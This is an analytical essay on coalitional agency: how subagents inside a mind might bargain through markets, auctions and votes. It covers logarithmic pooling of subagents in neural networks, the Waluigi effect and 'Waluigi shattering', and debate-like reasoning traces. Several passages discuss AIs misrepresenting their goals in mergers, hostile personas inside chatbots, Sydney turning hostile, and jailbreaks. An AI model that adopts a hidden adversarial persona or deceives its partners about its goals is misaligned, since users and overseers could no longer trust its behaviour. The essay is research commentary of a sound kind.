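Even this procedure rewards honest cutting only when the cutter doesn't know the chooser's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate, Bob likes only chocolate, and Alice likes everything equally. She can cut a piece containing 60 percent of the chocolate and nothing else. Bob takes it, and Alice keeps 70 percent of the cake. Bob still gets more than half of what he wanted, so the procedure protects him, but Alice gains by cutting unevenly. Subagents that share one brain might know each other's tastes very well.

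Ngo lists some simpler procedures. Each subagent could control one type of decision, or the members could draw lots for each decision, vote between two options, or let one member choose who decides. These all give members a kind of control that extends to problems nobody foresaw. Bargaining over outcomes in advance doesn't, because the parties would need to settle what to do in every possible situation, and 30 yes-or-no facts already produce over a billion situations. Ngo therefore thinks subagents should bargain over how to make decisions, and he compares four things they could agree on:

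| What the members adopt | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A complete plan | Wastes nothing | Doesn't cover new problems |
| One utility function | Obeys the axioms of expected utility | Inflexible, and the members may have no way to build it |
| Any decision procedure | Flexible, and the members can build it | Members may gain by manipulating it |
| An incentive-compatible procedure | Also stable when members act strategically | Hard to design and to reason about |

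Such a procedure is hard to reason about partly because it has no beliefs or goals of its own. A maximizer does whatever it expects will best serve its goals, whereas a voting rule only turns the members' votes into a decision. So far Ngo has described rules for reaching decisions, and he still needs to describe an agent.

### Markets, auctions and votes in one mind

Ngo's second route starts from active inference, which already describes a whole agent with beliefs and goals. He defines a subagent here as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within the larger agent. The stricter the standard of consistency, the smaller the clusters, which can range from an ideology down to all of a person's beliefs and goals about one object.

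When clusters disagree, the usual method is to average their predictions, weighted by confidence. A subagent can then gain influence by overstating its confidence. Suppose one subagent gives rain a 60 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. With equal confidence the average is 40 percent, but it rises to 50 if the first subagent triples its stated confidence. Ngo would replace the average with three mechanisms.

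For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. If a share that pays $1 when it rains costs $0.40, a trader who thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent expects to gain $0.20 on each share. Traders who are wrong too often lose money. Traders can also profit by removing contradictions. If shares in "rain" cost $0.50 and shares in "no rain" cost $0.60, anyone can sell one of each for $1.10 and pay out only $1. Garrabrant and others have developed a mathematical model of this kind of reasoning.

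A market works less well for actions, because a trader can profit by predicting any one step of a complicated plan, but carrying out the plan requires control of every step. Ngo therefore suggests auctioning the right to carry out a whole plan, as in the models of the mind that Kulveit found too narrow. A subagent that pays 12 for a plan that earns it 10 loses 2, so it has little reason to overstate the plan's value. One commenter pointed out that a subagent might still overbid now to mislead its rivals and profit later.

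Values can't be checked against outcomes, so Ngo proposes voting. In a random ballot, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Suppose Alice and Bob have one vote each, and each values their own favorite at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 7. If both vote for their favorites, each has an expected value of 5, so both do better by agreeing to vote for the compromise, which gives each of them 7. Ngo expects repeated deals like this to build coalitions within coalitions.

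However, the deals need enforcement. If Bob votes for the compromise and Alice goes back to her favorite, Alice expects 8.5. The random ballot rewards honest voting, but a side deal brings back the problem of trust that the ballot was meant to solve. Another weakness, Ngo notes, is that members gain by starting from extreme positions to win concessions.

A commenter questioned whether beliefs and values need separate mechanisms. In one version of decision theory, an agent has two probability distributions over the same events, one for how likely they are and one for how much they should happen. An event's expected utility is its probability in the second distribution divided by its probability in the first, so an event with 0.6 in the second and 0.4 in the first has an expected utility of 1.5. Each distribution could then have its own market, although nothing outside the coalition would ever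 settle the bets about what should happen.

The *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that Ngo's two routes lead to similar systems. Expected utility maximizers that bargain over a decision procedure under ideal conditions would, in many cases, choose something like this system of markets, auctions and votes. The system's beliefs would be its market prices, and its goals would be the results of its votes.

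Ngo supports this mainly with Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning, the source of the theorem that Kulveit and Hadshar found somewhat cruel. Like the machine in that theorem, a betting market shifts weight toward those who predict best. Suppose two traders with equal wealth give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and each spreads all their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. The price settles at 0.65. If the event happens, the traders end up with 62 and 38 percent of the wealth, a ratio of 1.6, which equals the ratio of the probabilities they gave the event (0.8 to 0.5).

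The match is striking, but it covers only beliefs. Nothing comparable supports the auction or the vote. Critch's theorem also assumes the players' beliefs and utilities are known, so it doesn't show what the players would agree to if they could lie about them.

### Is every efficient merger a single maximizer?

The most serious objection in the comments applies beyond the cake example. Two AIs that merge should want a result that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. Economists call the set of such results the Pareto frontier. Because the AIs can toss coins between options, the frontier never bends inward, and every point on it maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. For example, if each utility is the square root of the share received and Alice gets 64 percent of the cake, the utilities are 0.8 and 0.6. A single agent that weighted the two utilities by 0.8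 and 0.6 would choose the same split. So any merger that reaches the frontier already behaves like one maximizer, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one, and the coalition adds nothing.

Ngo doesn't dispute the geometry, but replies with the example of a marriage in which each spouse is responsible for some decisions. They will sometimes act inconsistently because they haven't had time to talk, which is wasteful. They could avoid the waste by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. But the other spouse would object, since a dictator has no incentive to keep caring about those wishes. Countries similarly accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone with all the power.

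Ngo also limits the question to merged agents that existing agents can build by consulting each other, whereas the objection covers any merged agent someone could imagine. The members often can't build a fully consistent agent without concentrating power in a way they would reject. He concludes that this setting needs a standard of rationality other than Pareto efficiency.

This answers the objection as long as the members can't verify each other. If they could, one maximizer would serve them all at least as well, and Ngo's theory would describe only a stage that agents pass through.

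One commenter thinks advanced AIs could verify each other by jointly building a successor, an idea from Tim Freeman. If A wants to prove to B that it runs a certain program, the two AIs supervise the construction of a new machine that runs the program. A then hands its resources to the machine and shuts down. Once both AIs have done this, they can merge their utility functions openly.

Ngo objects that this works only if the program contains an explicit utility function. If it is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching its construction reveals very little about its goals. A bargainer could also make a false claim true. For example, if A falsely claims that it gets very angry without cake, it might benefit from building a successor that really does get angry, which would "prove" the claim and get more cake.

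The commenter suggested basing the merger on records of how each AI was trained, and added that a superintelligent AI could probably guess another's real goals anyway. Ngo doubts this, because agents better at detecting deception face rivals better at deceiving, and a change in behavior may be sincere or a better disguise. Another suggestion was that AIs might learn to reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions. The precedent cited was that the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place, so that if a flock of geese set off the radar, the spies could report that no attack was under way.

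### Programs that read each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyzes an extreme case of such openness, in which the players are programs that can read each other's code before they move. The random-ballot deal has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this game, the simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program.

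*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how programs can cooperate without being copies of each other. Each one searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why this works despite its apparent circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists, and programs with enough time to search will find it. Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of argument by computer.

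The result supports the claim that transparency can replace trust, but it also makes merging less necessary, since the two programs cooperate while staying separate and keeping their own goals. Transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Nobody can yet derive a proof of cooperation from the weights of a large neural network, so Ngo's objection about uninterpretable agents still applies.

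The commenter who proposed joint construction also worried that if maximizers can merge easily, other agents, including humans, will feel pressure to become maximizers before they understand their own values. Ngo at first doubted that agents with explicit utility functions would be competitive, but then thought of companies, which can merge partly because they share the simple goal of maximizing shareholder value. Royal marriages once united countries in a similar way, by reducing each country's interests to those of its rulers. If a small council ever decides how advanced AI is used, a dictator could join in exchange for a seat, while a democracy might be too divided to accept such a deal.

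Ngo concludes that legible goals make merging easier, whether or not the agent is a maximizer. He hopes to get the benefits of simple goals without the usual drawbacks. He is optimistic partly because the universe has plenty of resources to share, and partly because few existing agents want simpler goals. Another commenter gives little weight to the size of the universe, since an agent with linear utility always wants more resources.

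### Must an agent be a coalition?

One objection in a longer critique of claims Ngo made at a conference on agent foundations is that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends. Another is that some useful agents have no subagents, such as a simple chess engine that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula. Ngo answers that the division stops at subagents with very simple tasks. For example, a subagent that picks up a cup within the next second could have a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over, and it hardly matters whether we call this a plan or a habit.

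The critic also thinks coalitions don't last. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, which cooperate so closely that the colony behaves like one animal. The critic expects successful subagents to become just as integrated, like parts of a machine. They might even draw lots for a leader and obey the winner, which would make the whole agent a maximizer again.

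Ngo replies that drawing lots is very wasteful. If satisfaction is the square root of a share, a lottery for the whole cake gives each side an expected utility of 0.5, while an even split gives each 0.71. He grants that countries often fall into dictatorship, but says that dictatorships tend to be overtaken by other countries. A commenter expects this pattern to last only until AI can do most human work, after which a dictator would no longer need a productive population.

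The critic's evidence from machine learning is mixed. The critic noted that the best reinforcement-learning systems aren't made by combining ten agents. The critic also doubted that mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text to a few of many small networks, were worth using. That doubt now looks mistaken, since many leading models have this design. But nobody has shown that the experts have goals, so their success doesn't support Ngo's view either.

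Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximizers become alike in the limit. The chess program Stockfish can ignore ordinary chess wisdom because it calculates so far ahead. An agent that can't plan this precisely in the real world needs some part that can object to a plan because similar plans usually fail, even when that part can't find the flaw. Ngo expects even significantly superhuman agents to have this limitation. The critic has since lost confidence that the standard theory of belief is complete, but still doubts that coalitional agency is the right replacement.

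### Is one scale special?

Ngo, like Jan Kulveit, wants the theory to be scale-free. He sees similar patterns in the parts of a mind, in people, in companies and in countries. Active inference, by contrast, treats one level as special, because it describes goals as cooperating inside an agent but agents as acting strategically toward each other. Ngo concludes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that if the principles of agency are the same at every scale, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa.

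One commenter argues that evolution does make one level special, that of the individual animal. An animal's organs survive or die together, so selection strongly favors cooperation among them. Separate animals can succeed at each other's expense, so selection favors a mixture of cooperation and competition between them. Group size also matters, because a group whose members all know each other can manage without the bureaucracy a larger one needs. For language models, the special level is the single model, since developers usually train each one alone. Models may also learn the human distinction between individual and group from human text.

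This is a good reason to doubt that the same behavior appears at every level. It is a weaker objection to a theory that describes every level in the same terms but lets the amount of conflict vary. Selection leaves some conflict even within a body. For example, some genes in mice spread by disabling the sperm that don't carry them, even though this can harm the animal. The commenter's argument also implies that the special level would move if developers trained teams of models on their joint results, and that the members of such a team should then behave more like organs and less like rivals.

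### Later work and possible tests

Ngo now supervises research fellows, and three of their recent projects bear on these disputes. One treats a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict. Ngo had earlier illustrated the problem with the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven. If the believer later concludes that there are no souls, keeping the old goal unchanged would mean acting on ever stranger hypotheticals. Dropping it would betray the earlier self, and a self that breaks its predecessor's commitments has little reason to expect its successor to keep its own. Ngo suspects that many agents would settle on keeping such promises, but he hasn't shown that they would. An AI faces a further difficulty, because training may change its goals regardless of what its subagents have agreed.

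The second project applies evolutionary models of selection at several levels to circuits in neural networks, which could show whether training favors one scale. The third extends Löb-style cooperation to probabilities. That would suit neural networks better, since an agent is more likely to have good evidence about another network than a proof about it.

In 2025 Ngo also co-wrote *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which models subagents as probability distributions and proves theorems about them. His later post *Aligning to Virtues* is less formal and proposes virtues as a target for alignment. Ngo concedes that virtues give an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether alignment has worked, but he expects this to become true of AI in general. None of this work proves that his two routes meet.

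One commenter asked what observations could test the theory. An agent's choices alone may not be enough. An agent that prefers a coin toss to either of its outcomes seems to violate the independence axiom, but it could be an ordinary maximizer that cares about how a decision is made as well as the outcome. Ngo asks a more useful question, which is what kind of coalition subagents would settle on if they bargained over it, and under which conditions. A proof that a broad class of bargainers would choose markets, auctions and votes would confirm the hypothesis, and a proof that they would usually choose something else would refute it.

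Researchers could also run the bargaining as an experiment in which AI agents choose between a single leader, a weighted sum of reported utilities and several ways of sharing power. They could vary how much of each other's code and records the agents can inspect. If Ngo is right about trust, agents that can't inspect each other should share power even when this wastes resources. If the agents chose a leader equally often with and without inspection, his main reply to the efficiency objection would fail.

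If the hypothesis is right, clusters of beliefs and goals inside a trained network should gain influence when their predictions come true and lose it when they don't, as traders in a market do. Testing this requires a way to find the clusters without assuming that they are agents.

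## A formal model of subagents inside a neural network

Finding subagents inside a trained network first requires an exact definition of a subagent. Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo propose one in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They formalize part of Ngo's idea of coalitional agency, with a rule for combining subagents into a larger agent and a test of whether each subagent gains from the combination.

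### Agents as probability distributions

In this model, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution expresses a goal as well as a belief, so an agent gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. For example, a part of a person that wants pasta for dinner might give pasta a probability of 0.8 and curry 0.2. In a language model, the outcomes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

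An agent's welfare is its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the part that wants pasta scores −0.22 if it gets pasta and −1.61 if it gets curry. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because developers train language models to raise the log probability of real text.

A larger agent combines the distributions of its members by *logarithmic pooling*:

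P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. The main alternative, linear pooling, takes a weighted average:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + …

Linear pooling has the same effect as picking one member at random and letting it decide, much like the random ballot that Ngo proposed for values. Logarithmic pooling gives every member a veto, because if any member assigns an outcome a probability of 0, the product is also 0.

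One argument for logarithmic pooling starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If each member's utility is its log probability, the weighted sum is the logarithm of the product above, apart from the rescaling. The merged agent chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(weighted sum), whereas Harsanyi's would always take the option with the highest sum. A weight of 0.51 therefore no longer gets Alice the whole cake every time.

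The design of neural networks is another argument for logarithmic pooling. The last layer of most networks adds contributions from many components to score each outcome, then turns the scores into probabilities by the same exponential rule. Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, so any way of splitting the scores into a sum is also a logarithmic pool.

### When every member gains

An agent gains from joining a pool if its expected score is higher when outcomes follow the pool's distribution P than when they follow its own distribution Pᵢ. The difference is the *welfare gap*:

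Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from Pᵢ and is never negative.

With only two outcomes, two agents that assign different probabilities can't both gain from pooling. Suppose one agent gives pasta a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.6, and they have equal weight. Their odds for pasta are 4 and 1.5, so the pool's odds are √(4 × 1.5), or about 2.45, and its probability is about 0.71. The agent at 0.8 loses 0.125, because the pool gives pasta a lower probability than that agent does. The agent at 0.6 gains 0.045.

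This happens because the pool's probability x always lies between those of its members, and each member's gap is (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)). The member with the stronger preference loses if both prefer pasta, and both members lose if they prefer different dishes. For example, if two agents give pasta probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the pool gives it 0.57, and the agents lose 0.32 and 0.23 respectively.

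With a third outcome, everyone can gain. In the next example, both parts of the person want pasta, but one's second choice is curry and the other's is salad.

| | Pasta | Curry | Salad | Change in each part's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part that prefers curry to salad | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | |
| Part that prefers salad to curry | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.070 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | +0.006 |
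| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.017 |

Logarithmic pooling penalizes disagreement. The two parts assign different probabilities to curry and salad, so pooling gives each dish √(0.07 × 0.03), or about 0.046, where an average would give 0.05. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 then raises them all slightly, so pasta, which both parts favor most, ends up with a higher probability than either part gave it.

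Under linear pooling, at least one member always loses welfare unless all the members are identical. An average of different distributions has higher entropy than its members do on average, so the entropy terms in the welfare gaps have a negative weighted average. The divergence terms can only lower the average gap further.

Lee and colleagues prove that unanimously beneficial groups of any size exist, whatever the weights, as long as no member has all the weight. In their construction, as in the dinner example, all members share a favorite and each has a different second choice. They also prove that some sets of agents can't form such a group under any positive weights. If one agent gives pasta 0.98 and another gives curry 0.98, with the rest spread evenly over the other two dishes, each loses about 2.3 under equal weights.

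### What counts as a gain

The divergence is never negative, so an agent can gain only if the pool is more certain than the agent was. In the dinner example, entropy falls from 0.386 to 0.372, and subtracting a divergence of 0.008 leaves the gain of 0.006.

This is a strange property for a measure of welfare. An agent's expected score is highest when its most likely outcome happens every time. An agent that gives pasta a probability of 0.6 would therefore be best off with pasta every night, and it gains by joining a more confident copy of itself. If the agent instead wanted its dinners to match its distribution, with something other than pasta two nights in five, a natural measure of its welfare would be −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is zero when the pool equals the agent's own distribution and negative otherwise. No agent could ever gain from joining a pool under that measure, so the theorem that everyone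 can gain depends on using the log score.

Network training only partly justifies that choice. During training, the outcomes come from real text, so a network can raise its score only by predicting better. In the theory, the pool itself produces the outcomes, so a member's score can also rise because the pool has become more predictable.

The welfare gap also compares membership with complete control, so an agent passes the test only if the pool serves it better than deciding everything alone would. Subagents in one of Ngo's coalitions don't usually have that option, since a subagent that leaves still has to deal with its rivals. A negative gap therefore doesn't show that a coalition would break up, because a subagent that loses 0.125 compared with complete control might still much prefer the pool to a fight. An indifferent partner can also produce a negative gap, although in ordinary bargaining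 such a partner is the easiest kind to have. An agent that gives pasta 0.8 and pools equally with one that gives it 0.5 ends up at 0.67 and loses 0.18, because the partner's weight pulls the result toward 0.5.

Whether two parts form a mutually beneficial group also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we record dinner only as "pasta" or "something else", the two parts in the table become identical, with 0.90 and 0.10 each. Neither then gains from pooling, so they no longer form a mutually beneficial group. This is a problem for a scale-free theory, because moving up a level usually means leaving out detail.

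### Splitting an agent into subagents

The model does meet Kulveit's first requirement, since members and groups are the same kind of object. Replacing a member with a team that pools to the same distribution also leaves the group's overall distribution unchanged.

However, the model allows too many teams. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be divided into any number of distinct subagents. For two subagents of equal weight, one can have almost any distribution Q, as long as the other's is proportional to P²/Q, where P is the whole agent's distribution.

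Suppose a chatbot gives a helpful reply with probability 0.90, a refusal with 0.09 and an insult with 0.01, and Q is a persona that insults people 80 percent of the time, helps 10 percent and refuses 10 percent. The recipe then produces a partner that helps 99 percent of the time and insults someone about once in 65,000 replies. Pooled equally, the two personas reproduce the polite chatbot exactly. The same recipe would have worked for a persona that nearly always refuses, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot contains a hostile persona. Researchers can even fix several subagents in advance and still find others that complete the set. The existence of a factoring is therefore not evidence of what is inside a network.

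Requiring every member to gain rules out many of these factorings. For example, the insulting persona loses about 1.6 by belonging to the chatbot, so this factoring fails. But the requirement doesn't single out one correct factoring. If a factoring passes with every gap above zero, infinitely many slight variations of it also pass, because the gaps change smoothly as the members change.

A parent's gain also need not reach its children. In the dinner example, the part that prefers curry gains 0.006 from the pool. Divide it into two equal subagents that differ mainly about salad:

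| | Pasta | Curry | Salad | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | +0.006 |
| Child that avoids salad | 0.925 | 0.072 | 0.003 | −0.18 |
| Child that likes salad | 0.709 | 0.055 | 0.236 | +0.23 |

The children's pooled distribution is exactly the parent's, but the child that avoids salad is worse off in the larger group. The paper's example is a person who fits well into a productive team although their desire for sleep does not. This complicates Ngo's picture of coalitions within coalitions, because a deal that satisfies all the members may still leave some of their parts with a reason to undermine it.

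Near-copies could make the unanimity test too easy to pass. Exact copies of an agent neither gain nor lose by pooling, but tiny changes to the copies might let every one of them gain a little. Lee and colleagues show that the gains and losses from small changes normally cancel, so some copy loses. They conclude that trivial duplication can't produce unanimous gains, but the theorem in their appendix has an exception for changes that are uncorrelated with the pool's log probabilities. The dinner example falls under this exception. If the two parts are (0.90, 0.055, 0.045) and (0.90, 0.045, 0.055), they are almost identical, yet each gains about 0.0003, which is enough to pass the test.

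### The Waluigi effect

The part of the paper most directly relevant to AI safety concerns good and bad personas. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) claimed that training a language model to have a good trait makes it easier to draw out the opposite trait. Nardo named the effect after Waluigi, the mischievous rival of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games.

Nardo's example is a chatbot named Bob, whose prompt has him agree that croissants are terrible. A reader who found this dialogue at the start of a novel might guess that Bob secretly loves croissants and will later join a rebellion. A language model was trained on many such stories, so it partly imitates a rebel. Nardo adds that people tend to write rules down where others break them, and that once a character is clear, specifying its opposite takes little extra information.

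Nardo also conjectured that the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely the chatbot is to turn into its Waluigi. Because Waluigi can pretend to be loyal but Luigi never rebels, one rebellious reply rules out Luigi, while a loyal reply rules out neither. The main evidence was Microsoft's Sydney, which turned hostile in some conversations and, in the examples Nardo had seen, never turned friendly again.

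This argument shows that the change is hard to reverse, but not that it is bound to happen. Suppose the model starts as 90 percent Luigi and 10 percent Waluigi, and a Waluigi reveals itself in 5 percent of its replies. Each loyal reply is slight evidence for Luigi, and after 20 of them Waluigi's share has fallen to about 4 percent. The chance that the chatbot ever rebels is at most 10 percent, however long the conversation lasts. The conjecture is more plausible if the model can see only recent text, because it then loses the evidence from earlier loyal replies.

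LessWrong's entry on the *Waluigi effect* counts most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training, as examples of the effect. But a successful jailbreak shows only that the model can behave badly. To support Nardo's claim, researchers would have to show that the bad behavior was harder to draw out before the model learned to behave well.

### Why strengthening Luigi can strengthen Waluigi

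Nardo's conjecture is about a conversation that gradually reveals which character is speaking. Lee and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which involves the weights of several personas in a logarithmic pool at a single moment. By their theorem, if developers increase Luigi's weight but hold the model's overall behavior nearly fixed, the weights of other personas must change to offset the increase.

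The table shows an exact case with two outcomes, a good reply and a bad one.

| Persona | Chance of a good reply | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 90% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Waluigi | 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Whole model | | 75% good replies | 75% good replies |

Luigi's weight rises by 0.1, but the model's behavior stays the same because Waluigi's weight also rises by 0.1. If Luigi's weight had risen by 0.1 while the neutral persona's fell by 0.1 and Waluigi's stayed the same, the chance of a good reply would have risen to 79 percent.

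Lee and colleagues generalize this by giving each persona a profile vᵢ, which is its log probability for each outcome minus the average of its log probabilities under P. The average under P of the product of two profiles is written ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. Two personas are opposed if this average is negative, which means that one tends to favor what the other disfavors. The size of a profile, ‖v‖, is the square root of ⟨v, v⟩.

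Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, and the change in the whole model's log probabilities has size at most ε. If Waluigi is the only opposed persona and nobody weakens the other good ones, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least

(δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖) ÷ |⟨v_W, v_L⟩|

apart from an error that becomes negligible for small changes. In the table, ‖v_L‖ is about 0.95 and Waluigi's profile is the exact opposite of Luigi's. With ε = 0 the formula gives 0.1, as the table shows. With ε = 0.05 it gives 0.047, and when ε reaches about 0.095, Waluigi's weight doesn't have to rise at all. That is also roughly the size of the change from 75 to 79 percent.

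The paper's version of this special case mistakenly assumes that no persona apart from Waluigi loses weight. The weights must add up to 1, so Luigi and Waluigi can't then both gain. Letting a neutral persona lose weight, as in the table, fixes this. The mistake doesn't affect the general theorem.

The result depends mostly on the limit on overall change. Developers strengthen a good persona to make the model behave better. If its behavior hardly improves, something must have offset the stronger persona, and the theorem gives the size of that offset. Lee and colleagues justify the limit partly by the penalty that developers often impose during fine-tuning to keep a model close to its earlier version. A penalty that holds the divergence between the new and old models to B allows a change of about √(2B), so a limit of 0.005 on the divergence gives ε = 0.1. Such a limit is realistic, but in practice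 developers choose one large enough to allow the change in behavior they want.

The other justification is that a small change keeps the model within the range where all its members gain from the pool. But ordinary training isn't designed to preserve the welfare of a network's parts. The compensation also doesn't require every member to gain. The personas in the table can't all gain because there are only two outcomes, yet Waluigi's weight still rises.

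The theorem also holds each persona fixed and lets only the weights change, whereas real training could make the Waluigi persona itself milder. And a higher weight doesn't necessarily make a persona easier to draw out. The model in the table gives good replies 75 percent of the time both before and after the change, so the extra Waluigi weight would matter only if a later prompt could act on one persona separately. The theorem doesn't cover how prompts do that.

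### Bringing out the bad persona in order to suppress it

Lee and colleagues also prove that deliberately eliciting the Waluigi persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. They recommend this method, which they call "Waluigi shattering".

The proof treats each persona as a direction in which developers can push the model. For a small change of size ε, the largest possible reduction in the probability of bad outcomes is ε times a length that measures how well the available directions can separate bad outcomes from good ones. Adding a new direction increases this length, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the new value. Suppose bad outcomes have a 10 percent probability and the existing personas give a length of 0.12. If eliciting Waluigi adds 0.16 at a right angle, the length becomes √(0.12² + 0.16²), or 0.20. With ε = 0.1, the best reduction rises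 from 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points. These results are first-order approximations, which ignore effects that become negligible when ε is small.

The proof doesn't require the new persona to be bad, so it gives no special reason to elicit a villain. Because a direction can be used both ways, a new persona that is unusually good at avoiding the bad outcomes would add just as much length. The theorem shows that developers can do better with an additional relevant control than without it, which is true of almost any optimization problem.

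The proof also does not account for the side effects of eliciting a Waluigi persona. Training a model to behave badly changes the model, which may use up part of the budget. The bad behavior may also spread to other settings, as in the insecure-code finding. The benefit may be small too, because fine-tuning can adjust every parameter of a network. If ordinary training can already push the model in the Waluigi direction, eliciting the persona first adds nothing.

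Lee and colleagues call this part of their work "a theoretical baseline". They don't claim to have identified a circuit or persona in any actual model, and they treat "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names for components of a probability distribution.

### Tests on trained networks

In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor measured the welfare gap in the open language models Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the theory. They divided each network's components into groups and counted a division as feasible if no group had a negative gap. Random divisions were often feasible in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best divisions found so far, found a feasible one in all but one of the trained cases.

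They then scrambled the networks' parameters while keeping the spread of values in each block the same. Feasible divisions became much rarer, both in random sampling and in the search. The search result is particularly useful because a powerful search might have found a feasible division in any network. The gap therefore seems to depend on something networks learn.

Ren and colleagues leave open whether that something is subagents or a more general kind of coherence. The formula suggests an explanation that doesn't involve agents. A group can gain only if the whole network is more certain than the group alone. Training teaches components to combine their evidence into confident predictions, and scrambling destroys this ability. Researchers could test this explanation by running the same measurement on a simple image classifier, which few people would describe as a coalition. If its components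 passed as often as Llama's, the gap would not be a good detector of subagents.

This experiment doesn't test the Waluigi theorems, and apparently nobody else has tested them either. To test a prediction suggested by the theorem about strengthening Luigi, researchers could train copies of one model to be helpful under tighter and looser limits on overall change. If the theorem describes real training, the opposite behavior should become easiest to elicit in the copies where helpfulness training pushed hard against a tight limit. To test the advice about suppression, they could compare three procedures with the same total budget: training directly against the bad behavior, eliciting a bad persona before suppressing it, and adding a new good persona first. The budget would have to cover creating the persona. If adding the good persona helped as much as eliciting the bad one, there would be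 little reason to risk eliciting a bad persona.

A network with known subagents would be a better test of the basic theory, and researchers may already be able to build one. *Latent Agents* (Yi, Mueller and Lee, 2026) trained a single model to carry out internally a debate that normally takes several models. The model did at least as well as an explicit debate while using up to 93 percent fewer tokens. According to a summary of the paper, steering the model's internal activity revealed a separate subspace for each debater. Researchers could search such a model for the division into subagents with the best welfare gaps, then check whether those subagents match the debaters. A match would be the first good evidence that welfare gaps can identify subagents. If the best division cut across the debaters, the gaps would probably be measuring something else.

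## Several perspectives inside one reasoning model

Yi and colleagues trained their model to hold an internal debate, but other language models seem to develop a similar habit on their own. Developers make a *reasoning model* by rewarding a language model for correct answers, which teaches it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. These traces are full of questions, objections and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked whether the traces resemble a group discussion, and whether this explains why reasoning models get more answers right. They count Minsky's *Society of Mind* among the forerunners of their work.

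A voice in a reasoning trace might be a subagent that keeps the same goal across problems, or just a perspective that the model writes down and then drops. Only a subagent could bargain or form coalitions in the way Ngo describes.

### Counting voices in a text

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. The main comparisons pair DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B. All the models had to write down their steps. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviors in each trace. Across these and some related measures, its agreement with a human rater averaged 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

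| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | +0.345 | +0.459 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +0.213 | +0.378 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +0.012 | +0.293 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +0.191 | +0.344 |

The figures are differences in the share of traces that show a behavior more than once. The first means that, on the same problem and at the same length, a DeepSeek-R1 trace is 34.5 percentage points more likely than a DeepSeek-V3 trace to contain at least two question-and-answer sequences. The adjustment for length matters because reasoning models write much more, and a longer text has more room for every behavior. DeepSeek-R1 averages 3.2 conflicts per trace and DeepSeek-V3 only 1.5, but the adjusted figure for conflict is 0.012, which could easily be chance. The evidence for actual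 debate in DeepSeek-R1's traces is therefore weaker than the evidence for questions and changes of approach.

The judge also looked for twelve roles that sociologists use to describe group discussions. Both reasoning models' traces contained far more disagreement and uncertainty than their counterparts' did. But solidarity and antagonism, which includes putting others down and asserting oneself, each averaged 0.00 per trace in both models. A committee whose members had rival interests would probably show some of each, so voices that only doubt and correct each other are more like one person thinking hard.

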